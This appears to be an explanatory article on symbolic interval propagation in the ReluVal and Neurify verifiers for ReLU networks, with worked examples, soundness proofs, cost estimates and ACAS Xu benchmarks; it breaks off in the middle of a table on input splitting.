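# Symbolic interval propagation in ReluVal and Neurify for ReLU networks

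## The verification problem and the dependencies that plain intervals lose

Symbolic interval propagation computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs of a neural network whose inputs may lie anywhere within given ranges. It is used in neural network verification, where the goal is to prove statements about every input in a region, while testing can only sample some. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced the method to the field in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, with a tool called ReluVal. A second tool, Neurify, followed the same year with a revised version of the method. Both work on networks whose neurons apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z).

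Training fits a network to finitely many examples, and a slight change to an input can flip the output even if the network had looked reliable. Sampling more inputs does not rule out a flip somewhere between the samples. However, a ReLU network uses only additions, multiplications by fixed numbers, and ReLUs, and we can apply these operations to whole ranges of values as easily as to single values. But the obvious way of doing this yields ranges much wider than the true ones, often too wide to prove anything.

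### Networks, input boxes and properties

A feedforward network sends a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. If v is the list of values leaving one layer, the next layer computes

z = W v + b, and then v′ = max(0, z),

where training has fixed the matrix of weights W and the list of biases b. Each entry of z belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's pre-activation. The ReLU acts on each entry separately: it passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The last layer usually stops at z, so the network's outputs can be negative. Taken as a whole, the network is a function f that is linear in pieces. Once it is settled which ReLUs pass their value and which return 0, everything that remains is linear.

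A verification problem pairs a network with an input box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, and an output property, which is the set of acceptable outputs. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write the claim to prove as an implication that if x lies in the input set, then the network's output f(x) lies in the output set. An input in the box whose output falls outside the acceptable set is a counterexample. For an image classifier, the box might hold every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most ε, and the property might require the correct label to keep the highest score.

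A verifier can report that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and is right whenever it reports a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A bound is also called sound if no input in the box can violate it, however loose the bound is.

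The benchmark used throughout this literature is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turned those networks into a test for verifiers. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, making 45 in total. Each has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each also has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and five outputs that score "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory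 with the lowest score.

The benchmark's first property covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. The five-dimensional input box has a distance of at least 55,947.691, an own speed of at least 1,145 and an intruder speed of at most 60, and leaves both angles free. The property holds if the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500 throughout the box. Earlier certification work had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tested individual points and did not cover the inputs between them.

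### Solvers in 2017

Answering such questions exactly is hard in a precise sense. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some permitted input produces an output meeting given linear conditions is an NP-complete problem. Checking a proposed input is easy, because one only has to run the network on it. For the other half of the proof they turned logical formulas into networks. A clause such as "p or q or r", with each letter standing for 0 or 1, becomes the expression

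1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)),

which equals 1 if at least one letter is 1, and 0 otherwise. That costs one ReLU. A network that adds up n clauses of this kind can output n only if some assignment satisfies all of them at once, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of propositional logic. (The full construction needs extra ReLUs to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

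The practical difficulty is the number of cases. A neuron is stable if its bounds show that its pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole box, and its ReLU then acts as a linear function. If the bounds allow both signs, the neuron is unstable and its ReLU has two cases. With n unstable neurons, the naive method may have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear problems, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron one variable for the pre-activation and one for the output, and adds the negation of the property as a constraint. It then runs the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm that starts from an assignment breaking some constraints and repairs them one at a time. The new idea in Reluplex was to let a neuron's two variables temporarily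 violate the ReLU relation and to repair that violation in the same way. Reluplex splits the problem into the neuron's two cases only after it has repaired the same pair five times. An assignment that satisfies every constraint is a counterexample, and the property holds if every branch ends in a contradiction.

Delaying the splits helped Reluplex outperform the other solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two general SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat, solved two queries each, and two others solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, solved three. According to its logs, it finished quickly on every query that needed no case split and ran out of time on the rest.

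Reluplex proved the distant-intruder property on 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours in total and more than 1.5 million splits, and it ran out of time on the other four. It also failed to finish checking a property about large vertical separation on a single network, where the input box was large. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies Reluplex's approach to convolutional networks.

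Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, attacked the case count with an approximation. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation c lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and let d be the neuron's output. The exact relation d = max(0, c) is a bent line. Ehlers replaced it with three linear inequalities:

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

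Together they describe a triangle that contains the bent line, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Since every constraint is now linear, a linear-programming solver can check the whole network at once without choosing a case for any neuron. If this looser description allows no violation, the network has none. Otherwise, a logical solver starts fixing neurons to one case or the other, and the linear program checks each partial choice. If a partial choice allows no violation, the solver discards every way of completing it.

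Ehlers' tool, Planet, spent most of its time solving linear programs and could be slow even on a small network. The test network for handwritten digits had only 18 ReLU nodes and 48 nodes that take a maximum. Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the pixels away from the image's edge by up to 8 percent each could not make the network classify a certain 3 as a 4. When the limit was 12 percent, it had no answer after four hours.

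The bounds l and u determine the triangle. Its area is u·|l|/2, so halving both bounds cuts the area to a quarter. Ehlers computed initial bounds with ordinary interval arithmetic, then tightened them with further linear programs. In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the improved bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Good bounds thus greatly reduced the search the solvers had to do. Because computing them also took far less time than a solver call, ReluVal was able to rely on bounds without a solver.

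### Interval arithmetic on a network

Plain interval propagation passes two numbers per neuron from layer to layer, a lower and an upper bound. It needs only a few rules.

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Multiplication by a weight w ≥ 0: w·[a, b] = [wa, wb].
- Multiplication by a weight w < 0: w·[a, b] = [wb, wa]. The ends trade places, because the largest input now gives the smallest product.
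- ReLU: max(0, [a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

A bias shifts both ends of an interval equally. For example, if a neuron has pre-activation 2s − 3t + 1, with s in [0, 2] and t in [0, 1], the first term lies in [0, 4] and the second in [−3, 0]. Adding the bias puts the pre-activation in [−2, 5], so the neuron's output lies in [0, 5]. The neuron is unstable because its pre-activation interval includes both negative and positive values. Bounding a whole network takes one pass of this kind, which requires roughly twice the computation of running the network on a single input.

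The bounds are sound because each propagation rule is sound. If s and t lie in their intervals, then s + t lies in the sum of the intervals, and any multiple of s lies in the same multiple of its interval. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps values between a and b to values between max(0, a) and max(0, b). Applying these rules forward from the input box therefore keeps every neuron's true value, including the outputs, inside its interval. Wang and colleagues prove this through inclusion isotonicity: shrinking the input interval always gives an output interval contained in the earlier one. When the box shrinks to a single point x, the interval calculation becomes the ordinary calculation of f(x), so f(x) must lie inside the interval computed for any box that contains x.

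In exact arithmetic, the property holds if the output interval lies inside the acceptable set. If the interval extends outside the set, there may be a counterexample, or the interval may be too wide to prove the property. Plain interval propagation is therefore sound but incomplete, and its usefulness depends on how wide its intervals get.

### The dependency problem

Each rule above gives exact bounds when applied once to quantities that vary independently. In the small example, s = 0 and t = 1 give the lower bound, −2, and s = 2 and t = 0 give the upper bound, 5. Looseness appears when two quantities depend on the same input.

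Wang and colleagues illustrate the lost dependencies with a network that sends one input x, between 0 and 1, to two neurons computing 2x and −x, and then adds the results. The sum is just x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic adds the range of 2x, [0, 2], to the range of −x, [−1, 0], and gets [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. The sum could be −1 only if 2x were 0, which needs x = 0, and −x were −1, which needs x = 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it doesn't track that both terms depend on the same x. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem.

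ReluVal's running example is a network of five neurons, two of which are inputs. Wang and colleagues present it as a toy steering controller in which x is the distance to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and y is the intruder's angle of approach, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and the other computes x + y. Each then applies a ReLU, and the network outputs the first result minus the second. The property to prove is that this output, a steering angle, stays below 20.

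For the first hidden neuron, 2x lies in [8, 12] and 3y in [3, 15], so the sum lies in [11, 27]. For the second, the sum of [4, 6] and [1, 5] is [5, 11]. Both intervals are positive, so the two ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output's lower bound is then 11 − 11 = 0, and its upper bound is 27 − 5 = 22.

| Quantity | Plain interval | Input that gives the lower end | Input that gives the upper end |
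|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3y | [11, 27] | x = 4, y = 1 | x = 6, y = 5 |
| x + y | [5, 11] | x = 4, y = 1 | x = 6, y = 5 |
| Output | [0, 22] | none | none |

Since 22 exceeds 20, the pass cannot show whether the property holds. But no input produces 22, because the first neuron would have to output 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second would have to output 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1. The lower bound of 0 is also unreachable, because it needs the first neuron at its minimum and the second at its maximum. Both ReLUs pass their values through, so the output is simply x + 2y, which ReluVal's symbolic intervals recover automatically. The true output ranges from 11 − 5 = 6 at x = 4 and y = 1 to 27 − 11 = 16 at x = 6 and y = 5, so the steering angle stays well below 20.

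The whole error comes from the missing cancellation. In the true output, the coefficient of x is 2 − 1 = 1 and that of y is 3 − 1 = 2. The input x varies over a width of 2 and y over a width of 4, so the output varies over a width of 1·2 + 2·4 = 10. Plain intervals can only add widths, so they in effect use coefficients of 2 + 1 = 3 for x and 3 + 1 = 4 for y, which gives a width of 3·2 + 4·4 = 22.

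Shared inputs make plain intervals overestimate the range only when the same input reaches a neuron through paths of opposite sign. If the last layer added the two hidden neurons, the output would be 3x + 4y, and plain intervals would give its exact range, [16, 38]. A trained network with weights of both signs and 50 neurons per layer has a great many such opposite-sign paths.

Overestimation gets worse with depth. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* that the overestimation factors of the individual steps in a chain of computations tend to multiply. They give the example of repeatedly applying a function to its own output. The true values quickly converge to a constant near 0.559, while the computed intervals grow without limit. A neural network is also a chain of computations, and each layer works on intervals that the previous layer has already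 widened.

A smaller input box reduces the absolute error, but the computed interval can remain just as wide relative to the true range. For x(10 − x) with x between 3 and 5, Stolfi and de Figueiredo get the interval [15, 35], five times as wide as the true range of [21, 25]. With x between 3.9 and 4.1, they get [23.01, 25.01], still five times as wide as the true range of [23.79, 24.19]. The absolute error falls from 16 to 1.6 because the box is a tenth as wide. One can therefore cut a box into small pieces and bound each separately, as ReluVal also does, but this can take thousands of pieces even for one variable.

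### Keeping linear dependence on the inputs

This difficulty is much older than neural network verification. Ramon Moore formalised interval analysis in the 1960s to get guaranteed results from computers that round their numbers, but overestimation limited its use in many applications. Numerical analysts addressed this by storing more than two numbers for each quantity. If the computer also records how a quantity depends on the inputs, at least to a linear approximation, contributions of opposite sign can cancel before it computes a range.

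Hansen (1975), in *A generalized interval arithmetic*, proposed an early version in which each quantity becomes a linear expression with interval coefficients, using the same fixed set of symbols throughout the calculation. Hansen claimed that this reduces the looseness of ordinary intervals to a second-order effect, which shrinks with the square of the input width. He cautioned that the method may be of no use when second-order quantities are too large to neglect, and he considered his rules for multiplication and division tentative.

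Comba and Stolfi introduced the best-known version, affine arithmetic, in 1993. It writes each quantity as an affine form,

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ,

where the coefficients are ordinary numbers and each ε is a "noise symbol", an unknown somewhere between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same symbol share a source of uncertainty. For the network that computes 2x − x, an x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε. Then 2x is 1 + ε and −x is −0.5 − 0.5ε, and their sum is 0.5 + 0.5ε, whose range is exactly [0, 1]. Additions and multiplications by constants lose nothing in this system apart from rounding. A network without ReLUs would get exact bounds.

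Other operations must be approximated by a nearby linear function, with a bound on the largest error as the coefficient of a new noise symbol. *Affine Arithmetic* (de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2002) gives the example of (10 + x)(10 − x) with x between −u and u. The true range has width u², while ordinary interval arithmetic gives 40u. In affine arithmetic x is uε, the two linear terms of the product cancel, and the remaining −u²ε² becomes a new symbol with coefficient u², which gives a width of 2u². With u = 0.1, the widths are 0.01 for the true range, 4 for plain intervals and 0.02 for affine arithmetic.

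The new symbol is a function of the old ones, but later steps treat it as independent, so its dependence on the inputs is lost. Each quantity also takes storage and computation in proportion to the number of symbols it contains. This overhead is small for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but significant for an image with hundreds of pixels. Hansen's fixed set of symbols keeps the expressions from growing, but according to de Figueiredo and Stolfi, it also fails to exploit direct correlations between intermediate values.

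The idea carries over perfectly to a stable neuron, because the ReLU is then exactly linear and there is no error to record. An unstable neuron is harder than any of the smooth examples, because second-order error depends on a function looking straight when one zooms in far enough, and the ReLU's corner at zero remains at every scale. If the pre-activation ranges over [−r, r], the straight line closest to the ReLU has slope 1/2 and still misses by up to r/4 on either side. The resulting error band has width r/2, which is half the width of the output's range however small r becomes. ReluVal and Neurify both keep linear functions of the inputs, as this older work does, but they differ in how they replace an unstable ReLU.

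## ReluVal's symbolic intervals

For every neuron, ReluVal stores a symbolic interval, which is a pair of linear functions of the network's inputs. Everywhere in the input box, Eq_low is at most the neuron's value and Eq_up is at least that value. Wang and colleagues call these functions "equations", hence the letters Eq. Because the bounds still contain the input variables, terms of opposite sign can cancel when a later neuron combines them, which cannot happen when the bounds are plain numbers.

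Storing a linear function of d inputs takes d + 1 numbers, one coefficient per input and a constant. With inputs x and y, 2x + 3y − 1 is stored as the row (2, 3, −1). Liu and colleagues stack these rows into two matrices per layer, one for the lower functions and one for the upper. Each matrix has one row per neuron and d + 1 columns.

The algorithm, which dates from April 2018, starts by setting both the lower and upper functions of each input x to x itself. It then works through the network one layer at a time, applying the weights and biases to the stored functions (the affine step) and then adjusting the results for the ReLU. After the last layer, which has no ReLU, it turns each output's two functions into a numerical lower and upper bound and compares these bounds with the property.

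### The affine step

Let W be a layer's weight matrix. Write W₊ for the same matrix with every negative entry set to 0, and W₋ for the one with every positive entry set to 0, so that W = W₊ + W₋. If Eq_low′ and Eq_up′ are the functions leaving the previous layer, the functions for the new pre-activations are

Eq_up = W₊ Eq_up′ + W₋ Eq_low′ + b,

Eq_low = W₊ Eq_low′ + W₋ Eq_up′ + b.

The symbolic lower and upper bounds cross over in the W₋ terms because multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval. The formulas in the ReluVal paper omit the biases, which Liu and colleagues restore by adding b to the constant column of both matrices.

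For an example in which the two functions differ, take two earlier neurons. One has lower function x and upper function x + 1, and the other has lower function 0 and upper function 2y + 1. A new neuron weights them by 2 and −1 and has a bias of 4. Its bounds are

Eq_up = 2(x + 1) − 0 + 4 = 2x + 6,

Eq_low = 2x − (2y + 1) + 4 = 2x − 2y + 3.

Using the upper function for both neurons in the first line would have given 2x − 2y + 5, which is not a valid upper bound. At x = 0 and y = 1 it equals 3, but the bounds on the two earlier neurons allow values up to 2·1 − 0 + 4 = 6.

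In the first hidden layer, each neuron's lower and upper functions are both its row of weights with the bias appended, because the inputs don't yet have separate lower and upper functions for negative weights to swap. The two functions stay identical through later layers as long as every ReLU along the way is stable. A network made only of affine steps would therefore give a single exact linear function for each output, as it would in affine arithmetic.

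### Concretizing a linear function

ReluVal must compute how large and how small its linear functions can get, both at each ReLU and at the output. Concretizing a linear function means replacing it with its maximum or minimum over the input box. The inputs vary independently, so we can maximize or minimize each term separately. The function reaches its maximum when every input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. It reaches its minimum when these limits are swapped.

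Suppose x and y both lie in [0, 1]. The lower bound from the example above, 2x − 2y + 3, has a minimum of 1 at x = 0 and y = 1. The upper bound, 2x + 6, has a maximum of 8 at x = 1. The neuron's pre-activation therefore lies in [1, 8].

The extreme value always sits at a corner of the box, and the signs of the coefficients identify the corner directly. This matters because a box with 784 input variables, one for each pixel of a small image, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Liu and colleagues write the same calculation in terms of the box's centre m and the half-widths r of its sides. For a function with coefficients a and constant c, it reads

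maximum = a·m + c + |a|·r, and minimum = a·m + c − |a|·r,

where |a| holds the absolute values of the coefficients. For 2x − 2y + 3 on the unit square, the value at the centre is 3 and |a|·r is 2·½ + 2·½ = 2, so the function ranges over [1, 5].

When the input set is a box, concretization finds a linear function's range exactly, apart from rounding. Neurify also accepts input sets with slanted sides, for which it has to solve a linear program to find the range.

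### The ReLU step

A ReLU keeps a linear function linear only if the neuron is stable. ReluVal uses the concretized bounds to check whether it is, then applies one of three rules.

- If the maximum of Eq_up is at most 0, the ReLU returns 0 for every input in the box, and both functions become 0.
- If the minimum of Eq_low is at least 0, the ReLU passes every value through, and both functions stay as they are.
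- Otherwise the neuron counts as unstable. Eq_low becomes 0. Eq_up stays if its own minimum is positive. If not, the constant equal to its maximum takes its place.

The algorithm also records the ReLU's possible slopes as [0, 0], [1, 1] or [0, 1] and later uses them to choose which input to bisect.

A one-input example shows why ReluVal cannot keep Eq_up unchanged for an unstable neuron. Let the pre-activation be z = x, with x in [−1, 1]. The lower and upper functions are both x, which takes both signs on this interval. If ReluVal kept x as the upper function after the ReLU, the upper bound at x = −1 would be −1, but the ReLU returns 0 there.

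Such an error can lead to a false proof. Suppose a network outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1). Since x + 1 is never negative on this box, the second neuron is stable and both its functions are x + 1. If x were wrongly kept as the first neuron's upper function, the output's upper function would be x − (x + 1) = −1, and a verifier would report that the output never exceeds −1. But the output is 0 at x = −1, where both ReLUs return 0. Under ReluVal's rule, the first neuron's upper function is the constant 1, so the output's upper function is 1 − (x + 1) = −x. The reported maximum is then 1, which is sound but higher than the true maximum of 0.

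ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0. Keeping the function would also have been sound, because x never exceeds max(0, x). The bound 0 is tighter than x where x is negative, but looser where x is positive. LeanCert's *Verified DeepPoly ReLU Relaxation*, a module of a library written in the proof-checking language Lean, uses the same bound. Its documentation describes y ≥ 0 as the simplest valid choice for an unstable neuron's output y.

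It is also safe to keep Eq_up when its minimum over the box is positive. The pre-activation z is at most Eq_up, so max(0, z) is at most max(0, Eq_up), which equals Eq_up when Eq_up is positive throughout the box. For an unstable neuron, this can only happen if Eq_low goes below zero somewhere in the box while Eq_up stays above it. The two equations are identical in the first hidden layer, so an unstable neuron there always loses both.

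Wang and colleagues mark the maximum of a function with a bar over its name and the minimum with a bar under it, so misplacing one bar makes the sound rule unsound. If the test for keeping Eq_up used its maximum, the neuron with z = x would pass, and the false proof above would succeed. In their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, the test must use the minimum, because the algorithm reaches the test only after finding that the maximum is positive. Liu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by writing separate functions for the minimum and the maximum, and their code also tests the minimum.

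The paper's prose describes the ReLU step less precisely than its pseudocode does. One passage says a ReLU replaces an equation with 0 if the equation can turn negative, which is right for Eq_low but would be unsound for Eq_up. Another passage handles the two equations separately and has no case for a neuron that is always off. If such a neuron's Eq_up has a maximum of −3, that passage, followed literally, gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of −3, although the neuron outputs 0. Algorithm 1 avoids the problem by checking for such neurons first.

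The descriptions also differ slightly when a minimum is exactly 0. The ReluVal paper's text keeps Eq_low only if its minimum is above 0, while Algorithm 1 also keeps it when the minimum equals 0, which helps with inputs whose range starts at 0. For an unstable neuron whose Eq_up has a minimum of exactly 0, Algorithm 1 replaces the function with the constant, but Liu and colleagues keep the function. All of these choices are sound, but keeping the function gives tighter bounds.

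### The steering network

In the toy steering controller, where plain intervals gave [0, 22], both hidden neurons are stable, so the ReLUs leave their functions 2x + 3y and x + y unchanged.

The output weights are 1 and −1. The affine step gives

Eq_up = (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y,

and Eq_low comes out the same. Concretizing x + 2y over the input box gives the true range, [6, 16], which proves in one pass that the steering angle stays below 20. The example is a favourable one, because neither ReLU does anything on this box.

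### A network that computes a maximum

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use an equally small network on which ReluVal performs much worse. Its two inputs, x and y, each lie between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, y − x), and the output is their sum. Since x is never negative, the first neuron outputs x. The second adds y − x if y is larger and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore max(x, y), and its true range is [0, 1].

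The first neuron's lower and upper functions are both x. Because the minimum of x is 0, Algorithm 1 leaves them unchanged. The second neuron's functions are both y − x, which has a range of [−1, 1], so the neuron is unstable. Its lower function becomes 0 and its upper function becomes the constant 1. Adding the two neurons gives the output the symbolic interval [x, x + 1], which concretizes to [0, 2].

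Plain intervals give [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2] as well, so on this network ReluVal gains nothing. The upper end of 2 requires x = 1, to maximise x + 1, and also requires the second neuron to output 1, which it does only at x = 0 and y = 1. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the general problem: concretizing a symbolic interval never sets an input to both its limits at once, but nothing similar holds for intermediate neurons. Once the constant 1 has replaced y − x, the x it contained can no longer cancel the x from the first neuron. (Hjort and Rezine give [0, 3/2] for symbolic analysis of this network and credit the analysis to both tools, but the figure comes from Neurify's sloped bounds.)

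The symbolic interval [x, x + 1] still contains more information than the numeric interval [0, 2], and that information can be useful in a deeper network. Let p and q be the outputs of the two hidden neurons, and suppose we add a second hidden layer in which one neuron computes max(0, p − q + ½) and the other passes p along. The new output is the first neuron's value minus the second's.

| Neuron | Eq_low before ReLU | Eq_up before ReLU | Symbolic interval after ReLU |
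|---|---|---|---|
| p: weights give x | x | x | [x, x] |
| q: weights give y − x | y − x | y − x | [0, 1] |
| r: weights give p − q + ½ | x − ½ | x + ½ | [0, x + ½] |
| s: weights give p | x | x | [x, x] |
| Output: r − s | −x | ½ | no ReLU |

The neuron r is unstable because x − ½ can be negative. But its upper function, x + ½, has a minimum of ½, so ReluVal keeps that function unchanged. In the output's upper function, the x in x + ½ then cancels the x from s, which leaves ½. ReluVal reports the output interval [−1, ½].

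Plain intervals put r in [0, 3/2] and s in [0, 1], so their output interval is [−1, 3/2]. The true range is [−¼, ½]. ReluVal's upper end, ½, is exact even though two of the four hidden neurons are unstable. If ReluVal had concretized both functions at every unstable neuron, r's upper bound would have been 3/2, the output's upper function would have been 3/2 − x, and the upper end would again have been 3/2. ReluVal's lower end, −1, is no better than that of plain intervals, because ReluVal replaces r's lower function with the constant 0, which cannot offset −x.

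### Why the bounds are sound and never looser than plain intervals

Wang and colleagues claim that ReluVal's interval always lies between the true range and the plain interval. With f(X) for the true output range over an input box X, and F(X) for the result of plain interval propagation, the claim is

f(X) ⊆ [min Eq_low, max Eq_up] ⊆ F(X).

They support it by arguing briefly that only concretization introduces error and that plain propagation amounts to symbolic propagation with every function concretized. A full proof by induction over the layers is not much longer and assumes exact arithmetic.

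Symbolic intervals are sound if Eq_low ≤ value ≤ Eq_up for every neuron and every input in the box. At the inputs, all three are equal. Suppose the bounds hold for one layer, and let v be the value of a neuron in that layer, with bounds Eq_low′ and Eq_up′. Multiplying v ≤ Eq_up′ by a positive weight w gives w·v ≤ w·Eq_up′. Multiplying Eq_low′ ≤ v by a negative weight w reverses the inequality and gives w·v ≤ w·Eq_low′. Summing these inequalities over the layer's neurons and adding the bias shows that a pre-activation in the next layer is at most its new Eq_up. A symmetric argument shows that it is at least its new Eq_low.

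It remains to take the statement through the ReLU, for a pre-activation z.

- If the maximum of Eq_up is at most 0, then z ≤ 0 throughout the box, the ReLU returns 0, and both functions are 0.
- If the minimum of Eq_low is at least 0, then z ≥ 0 throughout the box, so the ReLU returns z, and the old functions still bound it.
- If the neuron is unstable, its output is at least 0, which is the new lower function. For the upper one, let M be the maximum of Eq_up, which is positive. Then max(0, z) ≤ M, so the constant M is a valid bound. If Eq_up is positive throughout the box, max(0, z) ≤ Eq_up holds too, as shown earlier.

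So the statement holds for every neuron, including the outputs. An output's value is therefore never below the minimum of its Eq_low or above the maximum of its Eq_up, which proves the left-hand inclusion.

To compare symbolic intervals with plain ones, let [l, u] be a neuron's plain interval. The claim to prove layer by layer is that min Eq_low ≥ l and max Eq_up ≤ u. The inputs again satisfy it with equality. For the affine step, let [l′, u′] be the plain interval of an earlier neuron. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima of its terms. A term with a positive weight w is at most w·max Eq_up′, which by assumption is at most w·u′. A term with a negative weight w is at most w·min Eq_low′, which is at most w·l′. Adding these bounds and the bias gives the plain upper bound, so max Eq_up ≤ u. The same argument works for the lower bound.

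The ReLU turns the plain interval into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. If a neuron is always on, Eq_low and Eq_up do not change. The minimum of Eq_low is at least l and at least 0, so it is at least max(0, l), and the maximum of Eq_up is still at most u. If a neuron is always off, both symbolic bounds become 0. Since l ≤ min Eq_low ≤ max Eq_up ≤ 0, the plain lower bound is also 0, and the plain upper bound is at least 0. If a neuron is unstable, min Eq_low is negative, so l is negative and both methods give a lower bound of 0. The maximum of the symbolic upper bound is the same whether or not ReluVal keeps Eq_up, and it is at most u.

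This last case relies on ReluVal replacing an unstable neuron's lower function with 0. Keeping Eq_low would be sound, as the case of z = x showed, but its minimum is negative, while the lower bound from plain intervals is 0. ReluVal's bounds would then no longer be guaranteed to be at least as tight as those from plain intervals.

In the proof, the symbolic interval becomes tighter than the plain one only in the affine step, where the maximum of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the maxima. This happens if two terms reach their maxima at different corners of the input box, as 2x + 3y and −(x + y) do in the steering network, so the terms must contain input variables. If every neuron in the first hidden layer is unstable, ReluVal replaces all their symbolic bounds with constants equal to the plain bounds. From there on, its calculation is the same as plain interval propagation, however deep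 the network. ReluVal's advantage thus depends on having enough stable neurons, especially in the early layers, and a large input box tends to leave few of them. Input bisection helps partly because smaller boxes make more neurons stable.

### The cost of a forward pass

For a layer of m neurons in a network with d inputs, plain intervals store two numbers per neuron, or 2m in total. Symbolic intervals store two linear functions of the inputs per neuron, each with d coefficients and a constant, or 2m(d + 1) numbers in total.

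Multiplications grow by the same factor. Running the network on a single input takes one multiplication per weight, so mp for the layer. Plain intervals need two per weight, one for each end. In the symbolic affine step, each weight multiplies one whole row of d + 1 numbers for the new Eq_up and another for the new Eq_low, giving

2mp(d + 1)

multiplications. The first hidden layer is an exception and needs none, because its functions are just its weights and biases. Concretization adds up to three evaluations per hidden neuron, for the minimum of Eq_low and the maximum and minimum of Eq_up, each with d multiplications.

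Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks and on a classifier for MNIST handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons each and 10 outputs. The formulas give very different amounts of computation for the ACAS Xu and MNIST networks.

| | ACAS Xu network | Digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 |
| Numbers stored per hidden layer, plain intervals | 100 | 1,024 |
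| Numbers stored per hidden layer, symbolic intervals | 600 | 803,840 |
| Multiplications to run the network once | 13,000 | 668,672 |
| Multiplications, plain intervals | 26,000 | 1,337,344 |
| Multiplications, symbolic affine steps | 153,000 | 419,604,480 |

For an ACAS Xu network, the symbolic affine steps take about 12 times as many multiplications as running the network once, which is few enough to repeat for many small boxes. For the digit network, the factor is about 630. Concretization adds at most about 3 percent in both cases. The affine steps are ordinary matrix products, which ReluVal computes with OpenBLAS, a fast linear algebra library.

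Depth is much less of a problem, because each row keeps its d + 1 entries however many layers come before it. Doubling the number of layers of the same width therefore roughly doubles the computation. The algorithm can also discard a layer's functions once it has computed those of the next layer. In affine arithmetic, each unstable neuron would add a noise symbol, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, could end up with 305 symbols instead of 5. ReluVal avoids this growth by using constants for unstable neurons, but this is also why it loses the cancellation in the network for max(x, y).

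An input whose lower and upper limits are equal does not need a column, because its contribution can be added to the constant. The d in the formulas can therefore count only the inputs that vary, so checking a property takes far less computation when only a small patch of an image can vary than when every pixel can. If every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can vary, d is 150,528, and each weight after the first layer takes about 300,000 multiplications.

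## ReluVal's input splitting and its results

One symbolic pass over an ACAS Xu network takes little computation, so ReluVal can make many passes. When the bounds for the whole input box are too loose to prove the property, ReluVal cuts the box in half and bounds each half separately. Wang and colleagues call this iterative interval refinement.

### The refinement loop

ReluVal treats every box in the same way.

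1. It propagates symbolic intervals through the network and concretizes the output bounds.
2. If the bounds lie inside the acceptable set, the box is safe and needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, ReluVal runs the network on the box's midpoint. If that output violates the property, the midpoint is a counterexample.
4. If it does not, ReluVal halves the range of one input and starts again on the two smaller boxes.

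The boxes form a binary tree with the original box at its root. ReluVal has proved the property once every branch ends in a safe box, and a single counterexample refutes it. Only step 3 can establish a violation, because an output interval may be wider than the true output range. Users can also let ReluVal keep splitting a box that contains a counterexample, to find the box's safe parts. If the number of iterations reaches a preset limit, the tool reports a timeout.

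*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats ReluVal as a form of branch and bound, a general optimisation scheme that splits a problem, bounds the parts and discards those already settled. ReluVal has its own rules for splitting and bounding but no particular rule for which box to take next. If the property holds, ReluVal has to settle every box anyway, so the order only affects how soon it finds a counterexample when there is one.

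### Two examples by hand

For the toy steering controller, plain intervals gave an output of [0, 22], which is too wide to show that the angle stays below 20. Splitting the range of y, [1, 5], in half tightens the output interval.

| Box | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in [4, 6], y in [1, 5] | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
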